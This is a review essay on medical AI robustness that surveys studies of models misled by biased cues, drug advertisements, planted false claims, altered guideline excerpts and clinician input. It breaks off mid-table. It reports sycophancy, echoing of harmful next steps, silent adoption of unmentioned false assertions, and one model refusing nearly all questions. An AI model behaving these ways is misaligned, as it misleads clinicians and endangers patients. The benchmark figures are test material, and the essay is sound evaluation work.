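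The seven sentences also differ in how much weight they deserve. If most of a doctor's colleagues favoured another diagnosis, that would be good evidence for it, while the patient's views on herbal remedies would be almost no evidence. The sentence about what the hospital has used for ten years fits a choice of treatment but makes little sense when the options are diseases. An examination question contains enough information to settle the answer, so a model that follows one of these sentences instead is still making a mistake. But the size of the mistake reflects several things, including deference to other people's opinions. Schmidgall and colleagues called their examples somewhat simplistic and expected models to do even worse with the subtler biases of real practice.

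### Biased prompts in radiology

Radiology offers a harder test, because some of the evidence is in an image. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2026 study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, all in the style of radiology board examinations and all with four options. Five of the ten were reasoning models. Each question appeared once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three biased prompts:

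| Prompt | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring: a prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity: a hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority: a confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On the text questions, the confident statement lowered accuracy almost five times as much as the misleading fact did. On the image questions, all three prompts brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. If the prompts had only confused the models, accuracy should have been near 25%. Scores of 15% suggest that the wording steered the models towards particular wrong options, even though the images contradicted them. The models were already much less accurate on image questions under the neutral prompt, so they probably had little confidence in their own reading of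 the images when the text conflicted with it.

The reasoning models were more accurate overall, and the non-reasoning models did disproportionately badly on the image questions. Dietrich's team also tried two remedies, a warning to look for misleading cues and a worked example of the error. Each recovered only part of the accuracy lost relative to the neutral level.

A radiologist could easily type any of these prompts by accident. For example, asking a model to confirm "the obvious fracture" is an authority prompt.

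### The same cases for clinicians and models

Nadkarni and Omar compared clinicians and models directly in June 2026. They wrote 100 cases, each in two versions, one with a cue and one without. The cases involved everyday complaints such as coughs, headaches, chest pain and rashes. The cue was one extra fact about the patient, such as a trip, a job, an exposure or an illness in the family, that brings to mind a less likely diagnosis. Unlike in BiasMedQA, nobody in these cases expresses an opinion about the answer.

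Forty-seven people took part as clinicians: 20 attending or consultant physicians, 17 residents or fellows, 8 medical students and 2 in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 vignettes drawn from 21 of the families, 12 with the cue and 12 without, and picked the single most probable diagnosis from four options. This gave 564 answers in each condition, which Nadkarni and Omar describe as an interim dataset. They also gave 22 models the same instruction and vignettes from all 100 families. They class GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the three strongest models available at the time.

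On the 21 families that both groups saw, the results were:

| Group | Chose lure, clean | Chose lure, with cue | Correct, clean | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The cue made clinicians choose the lure 25.8 percentage points more often and models 83.5 points more often, a difference-in-differences of 57.7 points. Nadkarni and Omar calculated 57.6 points, with a 95% interval from 50 to 65, by resampling the participating people and models. For the three strongest models, the increase was 59.3 points, which is still a large 33.5 points more than for clinicians. Those three models were almost perfect on the cases without the cue, where they would have ranked well above the clinicians.

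On these cases, the same cues influenced both groups, but they influenced the models much more. Every model chose the lure more often than the average clinician did, at rates from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The models also chose the lure more often than the clinicians in each of the 21 families, so a few odd cases cannot explain the gap.

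The clinicians' average of 27.8% depends a good deal on who took part. With the cue present, residents and fellows chose the lure 15.7% of the time, attending physicians 29.2% and medical students 41.7%. The 17 participants in Israel chose it 13.2% of the time and the 26 in the United States 40.7%. These groups are small and differ in other ways, and the American participants were less accurate on the clean cases. A different set of volunteers could have moved the average up or down by ten points or more, though even the American participants chose the lure less often than the best model did.

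Clinicians and models were both tested under conditions unlike those of patient care. When clinicians correctly answered a case with a cue, they took a median of 9 seconds. The models' reasoning modes were switched off so that all 22 would run under the same settings. Many people use the leading models with reasoning on, and the reasoning models in the two earlier studies were more resistant, so these figures may overstate how often the strongest models would follow such cues in ordinary use. The figures best describe quick answers given without reasoning. Changing the instructions also raised or lowered the models' lure rate considerably, depending on the change.

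The published figures suggest that even these settings did not make the models fully repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran twice with temperature zero and the same random seed, first in a panel of 20 models dated 3 June and then in a panel of the strongest three dated 21 June. The percentages for each panel and model imply that it chose the lure in about 85% of the matched cue cases in the first run and about 67% in the second. Google may have changed the model in between, or the service that passed on the requests may have handled the settings differently. Either way, a difference of 17 or 18 points between two runs of one model is a reason not to read much into small gaps between models.

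### The other 79 families

The effect was much smaller across all 100 families. For the panel of 20 models, the lure rate rose from 23.1% to 57.9%, and for the strongest three it rose from 22.6% to 50.7%. Every family contributed the same number of answers, so it is possible to work out what happened in the 79 families that the clinicians never saw:

| Families | 20-model panel, clean → cue | Three strongest, clean → cue |
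|---|---|---|
| 21 matched with clinicians | 1.6% → 88.7% | 0.1% → 59.4% |
| All 100 | 23.1% → 57.9% | 22.6% → 50.7% |
| Other 79 (calculated) | 28.8% → 49.7% | 28.6% → 48.4% |

In those 79 families, the cue added only about 20 points, compared with 87 and 59 points in the matched ones. The matched families were unusually good at producing the effect, since models almost never chose the lure without the cue and usually chose it with the cue. Clinicians would probably also be swayed less by the cue on the weaker cases, so it would be unfair to compare these 20 points with the 26 that the cue added for clinicians on the matched cases. Nobody has tested clinicians on the weaker cases, so the 58-point gap may not extend beyond the 21 matched families. The interval from 50 to 65 doesn't cover this uncertainty because it comes from resampling participants, not cases.

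Results on the 79 families also give reason to doubt the answer key. The strongest three models agreed with the key on 99.1% of the clean matched cases but on only about 56% of the clean cases in the other families. They chose the lure in more than a quarter of those cases, even without a cue drawing attention to it. The models may be poor at these cases. Several of the cases may also have no clear answer, and if so, some of the changes after the cue are between two defensible diagnoses.

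### Most probable, or too dangerous to miss?

Nadkarni and Omar's worked example shows why the answer key is open to dispute. A 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The correct answer, according to the key, is an upper respiratory tract infection, such as a cold or another common viral illness. The added cue is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which is meant to suggest malaria. Nadkarni and Omar consider malaria plausible but far less likely than a common viral illness.

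The trip is also strong evidence, though. Suppose a clinic in a country with no local malaria sees 10,000 young people with a fever and a cough, and one of them has malaria. That patient has almost certainly been to a malarial region recently. If ten of the others have too, a patient who made such a trip has a 1 in 11 chance of malaria, or about 9%. If only one of the others has, the chance is 1 in 2. The trip raises the odds of malaria by a factor of about 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so it is easily the strongest evidence in the case description. These numbers are invented, but they show that the right answer depends on how common malaria is among feverish people back from Nigeria rather than among feverish young men.

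Specialist clinics for returning travellers have long found malaria to be a leading cause of fever after trips to sub-Saharan Africa. But their patients are often referred because a doctor already suspected a tropical disease, so their figures overstate the risk in general practice. The cough also makes a respiratory virus more likely. The answer key may well be right for this patient, but the prevalence sources that Nadkarni and Omar list cover common conditions in primary and ambulatory care, so they cannot establish which diagnosis is most likely in a returning traveller.

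Even if the answer key is right, the most probable diagnosis is only part of what a doctor needs. Severe malaria can kill within days and a blood test can detect it, so a fever after travel to a malarial region is a standard reason to test at once, whatever else seems likely. If missing a case of malaria did 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, testing would be worthwhile whenever the probability of malaria was above about 0.5%. At a 9% probability of malaria, the test would clearly be right, even though a respiratory infection could be by far the most likely diagnosis.

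A good decision-support system would name the respiratory infection as most likely and recommend a same-day malaria test, but the four-option question doesn't allow that answer. A model that picks malaria has arguably failed to follow the instruction to choose the most probable diagnosis, though in a clinic its mistake would lead only to one blood test. Picking the infection scores a point, but the score doesn't show whether the model would also have ordered the test.

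Neither group seems to have usually chosen the lure to be safe. Clinicians who picked it in a case with a cue gave their reason on the form. In 96 of 157 such answers they had anchored on a detail of the case, in 52 they judged the lure to be the most probable diagnosis, and in only 2 were they ruling out a serious disease. In those 52 answers the clinicians were disagreeing with the key, which is defensible for a case like the traveller's. A keyword search of 500 model explanations for cases with a cue found language about risk in 2.6% of them.

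Nadkarni and Omar point out that the clinicians chose the intended answer in 86.3% of the clean cases, and they take this as outside support for the answer key. It does support the key for the clean versions, but the dispute is about the versions with the cue, where the clinicians chose the intended answer in 54.6% of cases. They still chose it about twice as often as the lure, but using that figure to defend the key would be circular, because the study also uses it to measure how far the cue misled them.

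If the answer key is wrong for some of the cue versions, the models' 12.4% accuracy is too low, and some of the clinicians who resisted the cue were wrong. The finding that models react more strongly than clinicians to a single suggestive fact doesn't depend on the key, because it only compares how often the cue changed each group's diagnoses. A fairer test of accuracy would assign a probability to each diagnosis in the version with the cue, based on patients who share the cue, and ask for the next diagnostic test as well as the diagnosis.

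The contrast with BiasMedQA probably comes from the cases. A licensing question supplies many details that point to one answer, so one extra sentence has to outweigh a lot of evidence. When the patient is a young man with a fever and a cough, a model has little evidence to use, and his trip to Nigeria is the only unusual detail. LLMs are trained on many examination questions, in which such a trip is rarely incidental, so a model may have learned to treat it as the deciding clue.

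### Advertisements and acceptable choices

Some cues can change a recommendation without making it wrong. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues published a study of drug advertisements in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. According to Shryock (2026), *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient and treatment options in both versions.

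Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time when the advertisement was shown and 35% of the time when it was not, a net change in about one response in eight. In four instances, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that two of these involved the heart failure drug dapagliflozin. The main experiment offered four drugs per case, and the advertisement described the product without asking anyone to recommend it.

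The average combines results that differ widely between companies. According to Jeannot, the advertisement added more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. All the models were the versions available in February 2026.

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, and the shift was often among treatments that were all appropriate. An answer key that accepts several drugs would record no error for those shifts, so accuracy would stay the same. A flip rate that counts only right answers turning wrong would also miss them, but one that counts every changed answer would not. The shifts still matter because the advertiser knew nothing about the patient, so the advertisement carries almost no information about which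 of two suitable drugs would suit that patient better. Under Bayes' rule, a systematic shift towards the advertised drug is therefore an over-reaction, even though no single answer is wrong. The two drugs may also differ in price or side effects, which would affect the patient.

A doctor reading the answers would have had trouble noticing the advertisement's effect. In a subset of written responses, the models mentioned the advertisement 29.9% of the time, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot reports that responses recommending the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. The effect could be detected reliably only by comparing answers with and without the advertisement.

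These results come from one advertisement placed directly in the model's input and one question per conversation. A commercial chatbot might show advertisements beside its answers without passing them to the model, which would remove this route of influence. Shryock notes that the researchers did not examine whether the shift changed any prescriptions.

### A test that found no effect

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) also gave people and models the same test and found no significant bias in either group. The setting was the Polish boards that decide whether someone with a condition such as autism or ADHD qualifies for disability support. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists read invented case descriptions, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether the person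 needed constant or long-term care. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the same.

To test anchoring, the researchers grouped the person's difficulties at the start of the description instead of spreading them evenly through the text. To test representativeness, the habit of judging a case by its resemblance to a stereotype, they changed the attached photograph to show either a person with a neutral or happy expression or a person who looked distressed. Neither change significantly affected the ratings or care decisions of the experts or the models.

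Wodziński and colleagues warn that their samples were small and that the changes may have been too subtle. Each expert judged only ten cases, about five per condition if split evenly, and each of the seven models was run three times. The study could have missed a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that either the experts or the models are immune to anchoring.

The cues also differed in kind. BiasMedQA adds a sentence that names a wrong answer, and in the comparator study the cue is a new fact that points to one. Moving a paragraph or swapping a photograph neither names a wrong answer nor points to one. Models may follow a cue mainly when it singles out a particular answer, which would explain why these changes had so little effect. A direct test would use all three kinds of cue on the same cases, with the same models and clinicians.

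The experiment also found a problem unrelated to the cues, in that neither the experts' nor the models' ratings of how well a person functioned were significantly related to their decisions about care. The models granted care about as often as the physicians did and less often than the psychologists, who counted communication and social life among a person's basic needs. A system can therefore be unaffected by both manipulations and still reproduce one profession's view of who deserves help.

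## Does a false statement in the case change the model's answer?

Suppose the referral letter for the woman with a clot in her lung wrongly states that she has had no recent operation. A model may copy this error into its summary and still recommend a scan for a clot. Or it may rate a clot as unlikely because of the error and recommend something else. Copying the error puts a false fact into her record, where the next reader may rely on it, while changing the recommendation affects her care immediately. Most tests measure only one of these failures. A model can also follow a false statement without mentioning it.

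### Building on an invented detail

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested how readily models repeat invented medical details. They created 300 physician-checked vignettes, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. Six models, including GPT-4o, produced 5,400 answers. An answer failed if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a non-existent blood test measures.

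The six models failed in 66% of answers on average under standard settings. A prompt designed to reduce these errors lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice was probably not the main cause. Shorter versions of the vignettes produced slightly more failures than longer ones with the same medical content.

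These rates don't show how often a patient would have received the wrong treatment. A model that explained the imaginary blood test and then correctly recommended a scan would still fail. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to counting all such errors equally, because a clinician acting on an invented treatment protocol is different from one reading an invented citation. They tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist, and graded the errors by severity.

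### Checking a false recommendation

Omar, Sorin and colleagues also tested whether models recognise false medical advice when someone asks them to check it. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results in February 2026. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives the size of the study as 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, though Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, counts nine models and over a million prompts. The false advice came from three kinds of text:

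- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that doctors had inserted
- health myths that people had posted on Reddit
- 300 short cases that physicians wrote for the study

The models received each text with a plain question about whether it contained anything medically incorrect, and also with each of ten fallacious arguments for the false claim. The table combines figures from Dennstädt and Science-Based Medicine.

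| Text | Argument for the claim | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 32% |
| Discharge notes | none | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts | none | 8.9% |
| All | a senior clinician endorses it | 35% |
| All | ignoring it could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All | many people support it | about 12% |

Acceptance was also low for the cases physicians wrote. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weaker support for this than it looks, because the two sets contained different claims. People have often corrected popular health myths online, so a model may have learned that they are false. The claims doctors invented for the discharge notes were new, and some were close to sensible. For example, one note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed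 oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe it. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to write the same claim as both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

The effect of the arguments is easier to isolate, because the models were tested on the same claims with and without them. Most of the ten arguments made the models less likely to accept the claims, perhaps because phrases such as "many people support this" often accompany bad advice in their training text. Only the endorsement and the warning about consequences raised acceptance overall, by two or three percentage points.

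A model that summarises discharge notes in a hospital is usually not asked to look for errors, so it might pass on more false statements than these figures suggest.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall. The weakest models accepted up to 63.6%, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. A model can also get a low acceptance rate by calling everything wrong, and some models tended to do this. When the researchers asked whether the plain versions contained a logical fallacy, models wrongly said yes up to 62% of the time.

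### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered copy

Models can miss a false statement even when the true one is alongside it. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models 500 vignettes and asked them to choose the more trustworthy of two guideline excerpts in each. One excerpt was genuine and the other was a copy with one alteration. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

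The models' success in choosing the genuine excerpt over an altered copy depended on the alteration. In the supplement, Gorenshtein and colleagues report that the models chose correctly 93% of the time when the copy had an old date and an "archived" label, 66% for a fake citation, 60% for a reversed recommendation, 54% for deleted allergy information, 52% for a changed dose and 42% for a missing safety warning. The abstract gives higher failure rates than the supplement for some of the dangerous changes, but in both sources the models did about as well as guessing on those.

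The models also chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the genuine excerpt came first and in 36.7% when the altered one did. On the items with missing warnings, 11 of the 21 models scored exactly 40%. These included the best model overall (DeepSeek Reasoner, 78.2%), the worst (Mixtral 8x7B, 44.0%) and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first excerpt 96% of the time on the whole test. Such uniform scores suggest that most models did not detect the difference between the two excerpts and chose the first. If so, the scores reflect a failure to notice a missing sentence rather than a tendency to accept a false one.

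### How MedMisBench tests decisions

Unlike these three studies, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a false claim changes a medical decision. It used 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets: MedQA and MedMCQA, which contain medical examination questions; MedXpertQA, which is harder; MedJourney, a Chinese set that follows patients through their care; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

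An LLM filtered an initial set of 25,726 questions, keeping a question only if one kind of false claim could plausibly support every wrong option without making any of them right. This filter and other checks kept 95% of the questions from MedMCQA, a quarter of those from MedQA, and 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote a true sentence for the right answer to each remaining question and a false sentence for each wrong answer. This produced 48,889 false sentences of five kinds.

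| Kind of false claim | Example | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented exception | a mother's recent vaccination means that her family can skip preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| Wrong threshold | a heart attack patient should have metoprolol whenever systolic blood pressure is above 90 | 60.9% |
| Reversed order or relationship | an antibiotic must come before the scan that confirms the diagnosis | 53.4% |
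| Misread clue | fever, flank pain and blood in the urine should be treated as a kidney infection | 50.4% |
| Irrelevant detail | a recent blister on the eyelid means that the eye disease is herpes | 20.9% |

Each sentence was also randomly attributed to the patient or family, attributed to an authority such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol, or stated flatly with no source.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Each configuration answered the clean version of a question, then the same question with one false sentence, and then with the full set of sentences, one true and the rest false.

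### What one false sentence did

A single false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, with a flip rate of 51.5%. The targeted flip rate was 45.4%, so nearly nine in ten flips went to the option the sentence supported. For models with two reasoning settings, the table gives results for the higher one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one false sentence | Flip rate, one false sentence | Flip rate, true and false sentences |
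|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 18.7% |

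All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the questions without a false statement but had one of the worst flip rates. MedGemma's extra medical training did not prevent it from flipping. Web search, a warning in the prompt and more reasoning effort all changed the flip rates, but did not always lower them.

A Google model wrote the false sentences, so they might have been especially likely to change the other Google models' answers. To check, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the sentences for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate hardly changed (63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% with the new ones), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 35.0% to 40.6%.

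The source of the claim made a large difference. The average flip rate was 69.5% for claims from an authority, 65.2% for claims with no source and 18.5% for claims from patients. When the researchers swapped the sources on a sample of the questions, patients' claims remained by far the least persuasive. The difference between an authority and no source was less consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 94.1% of authoritative claims and 84.6% of unsourced ones, whereas GPT-5.4 flipped on 47.1% and 55.1%.

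The kind of falsehood probably matters less than the first table suggests. Each question received the kind that suited it, so invented exceptions usually appeared in treatment questions and irrelevant details in long case descriptions. Linzmayer and Elhadad, who used most of the same questions, found that the kind of claim mattered much less than its source. They attribute the apparent differences between the five kinds to an uneven mix of sources.

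### True and false claims together

When the models saw a true sentence for the right option and a false one for each wrong option, their average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the clean questions. But 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Multiplying each configuration's clean accuracy by its flip rate shows that about 12 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and about 11 must have gone from wrong to right. The true sentence gave the models knowledge they had lacked, which hid the harm from the false sentences.

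The 18.7% average combines two very different groups of models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had flip rates between 4% and 10% at both reasoning settings, and the lowest of these may be little more than noise. The three models with downloadable weights had rates between 32% and 52%. The strongest models could therefore usually pick out the true claim when it was present, but a lone false claim often misled them, and real records seldom include a correction beside a false statement.

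### Is following the claim always a mistake?

The panel that checked the questions for Zhou and colleagues included clinical students and researchers as well as clinicians, with an average of three years' experience after qualifying. They reviewed 89 of the altered questions, and two people reviewed 64 of these. They judged that 86.5% of the original questions had one clear best answer, that the answer key still held after the false sentence in 84.3%, and that the sentence was clearly false in only 73.0%. None of the reviewed questions came from MedJourney, which supplies a fifth of the benchmark, because some reviewers could not read Chinese.

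The faulty questions can't explain most of the flips. Suppose the answer key fails in 15.7% of all questions, and every one of those questions produced a flip. Out of 100 answers that were right at first, 51.5 flipped, and 15.7 of those flips would be excusable because they came from faulty questions. The other 35.8 would come from the 84.3 sound questions, a flip rate of about 42%. The sample is small, so the true share of faulty questions could be several points higher or lower.

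A model may also have good reason to defer to a guideline, since guidelines change after a model's training ends and hospitals have their own protocols. Suppose a model gives a treatment a 90% probability of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. The case then includes a statement that the hospital's protocol now requires a different treatment. If that statement is 20 times as likely to appear when the best treatment has changed as when it hasn't, the odds fall to 9 to 20, or a probability of 31%, and switching is reasonable. Most protocols that clinicians quote are genuine, so deferring to them works well in a hospital. A model that does so would score badly on the single-sentence test because every such claim in the test is false.

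This defence covers only some of the failures. Claims with no source flipped almost as many answers as authoritative ones did, so respect for guidelines cannot be the main cause. The models may instead have treated the extra sentence as part of the question, since examination questions rarely contain false statements. The defence also doesn't apply to diagnosis, because a hospital can choose its preferred antibiotic but not which disease a rash and kidney failure point to. The best response to a surprising protocol is usually to flag the conflict with standard practice and ask for confirmation, which the multiple-choice format does not allow.

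### How much harm could the answers do?

The same panel judged what might happen if someone acted on the answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. Another 41 answers were wrong but carried a low or moderate risk of harm. Only five were right and rejected the claim.

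The 38.2% share of seriously harmful answers uses the more severe rating wherever two reviewers disagreed. If both had to agree, the share would be 20.2%. In the cases that two people rated, they agreed on correctness 93.8% of the time but gave the same harm score only 62.5% of the time. However, excluding the cases where the sentence was not clearly false raises the share of seriously harmful answers to 44.6% (29 of 65).

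The review contained an unusually large share of wrong answers, so neither percentage estimates how often these models give dangerous advice after reading a false claim. At least 75 of the 89 answers in the review (84%) were wrong. Across the whole benchmark, the same three models at the same settings were wrong about 57% of the time when the case included one false sentence. The review is more useful for showing how serious the wrong answers were. Of those 75, 34 (45%) could have caused serious harm.

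### Assertions without evidence

A false claim can change a model's answer even if it has no medical content. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of false sentences that supported the same wrong option and had the same type of source. MedMisBench's sentences offer made-up evidence for the option, while the others only assert that it is correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
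|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

This is surprising, because evidence should be more persuasive than a bare assertion. Possibly, evidence gives the model something to check. If the evidence cites an exception for a drug, GPT-5.4 may recognize that the exception does not exist, whereas a bare assertion contains no reasoning to refute.

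The source of the assertion mattered here too. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than in the clean version when an authority asserted it without evidence. The increase was 53 points when the assertion had no source and only 4 when it came from a patient. This may help explain why the sentences in BiasMedQA, which also name a wrong answer without evidence, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by only about 6 points. Many of those sentences present the answer as the belief of a patient, colleagues or the model itself, which is easier to discount than a flat statement that the answer is correct.

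Bare assertions were also harder for a reader to notice. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' visible answers did not mention the assertion 73% to 93% of the time, compared with 10% to 54% for false evidence. When an answer did not mention the false claim, the model had followed it in 61% to 88% of cases if it was an assertion, but in only 2% to 15% if it was false evidence. So if an answer does not mention a false claim, a clinician cannot assume that the model ignored it.

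Evidence may have more influence in a longer conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on MedQA questions over several turns and found that misleading context often did more damage than a direct suggestion of the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to as low as 13.5%. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the opposite, but they used different models, wording and number of turns, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

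## Does the model give way when a clinician or patient is wrong?

People who consult a decision-support system often already have a view. A doctor may tell the model which diagnoses they are considering, and a patient may ask for a particular drug. A model that agrees with them whether or not they are right is sycophantic. Sycophancy is harder to judge than reliance on a false test result, because the person may have information that the model lacks, in which case the model should sometimes change its answer.

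### How a clinician's list changes the model's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this at Stanford and Microsoft with 61 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. They ran eight models, several of them at different levels of reasoning effort, which made 21 configurations in all. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

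- alone, with only the case description
- after expert input, which was a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, plus sensible next steps
- after misleading input, which was the same list with the right diagnosis deleted, plus next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest

The model had to list three to seven diagnoses in order of likelihood and suggest its own next steps. It was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

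Expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Every configuration improved, with gains ranging from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort to 44.2 for Qwen3-80B Instruct. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with a statistically clear drop in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B by 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro at high effort did not fall at all. GPT-5 fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher settings, but extra reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

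The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but put nothing in its place, so a model could follow the list and still add the right diagnosis itself. A plausible wrong diagnosis in its place might have done more harm. The averages therefore don't show that good advice helps models four times as much as bad advice harms them. Part of the drop with the misleading list may also be reasonable, since a diagnosis that a competent clinician leaves off is probably a little less likely.

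### Copying or reasoning?

The right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could gain 20 points just by copying. Lopez and colleagues call this echoing, where a model repeats the clinician's items as if it had reached them independently. After the model saw the list, the share of answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect was larger when GPT-4o received notes that real clinicians had written about six other cases. The share of its answers containing at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

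A model that only copied would include the right diagnosis every time after expert input and never after misleading input. No configuration came close to never including it after misleading input, so all of them were still contributing diagnoses of their own. But a model might also adopt a diagnosis from the expert's list because it explains the symptoms better than the model's own first guess, and the output would look the same as if the model had copied it. Lopez and colleagues accept that their design cannot measure how much of the gain comes from copying and how much from this kind of reassessment.

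Putting a wrong diagnosis, about as plausible as the right one, on half of the lists would help show how much of the model's gain from expert input comes from copying. If the model adopted the wrong diagnosis as often as the right one, the gain would be mostly copying.

Echoing is harder for a doctor to notice than open agreement. A doctor who suspects heart failure and then sees it on the model's list may count this as a second opinion, even though the model has only repeated the doctor's suspicion.

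### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading input also contained 259 unwise next steps, such as delaying a necessary treatment or ordering a needless invasive procedure. Clinicians rated each step on a World Health Organization harm scale and judged 246 potentially harmful. The table shows how many of these the models repeated. The number of steps at each harm level is calculated from the published percentages.

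| Worst likely harm | Steps | Repeated at least once in 20 runs (average) | Repeated in most runs (average) | GPT-4o, at least once | Gemini 3 Pro (high effort), at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated the most dangerous steps less often than the milder ones, although GPT-4o's rate varied little across the severity levels below death. The "at least once" columns overstate what a doctor would see in a single consultation, because a model that repeats a step in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of repeating it at least once in 20 runs. The column for most runs is a better guide to a model's usual behaviour. By that measure, 10 of the 21 configurations repeated none of the potentially fatal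 steps, while GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of them.

The table also includes harmful steps that a model would have suggested without the misleading input. That input increased the overlap between Gemini 3 Pro's answers and the harmful steps by about half a percentage point at most, so the model would probably have suggested nearly all of the steps it repeated anyway. The increase for GPT-4o was 34.2 percentage points. Lopez and colleagues found that the harm fell when they kept only the steps that recurred across runs or told the model that the clinician was unsure.

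### When the clinician argues

In another experiment, the model chose one diagnosis from its list and a simulated clinician disagreed. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. A useful model would switch often when its first choice was wrong and seldom when it was right.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
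|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
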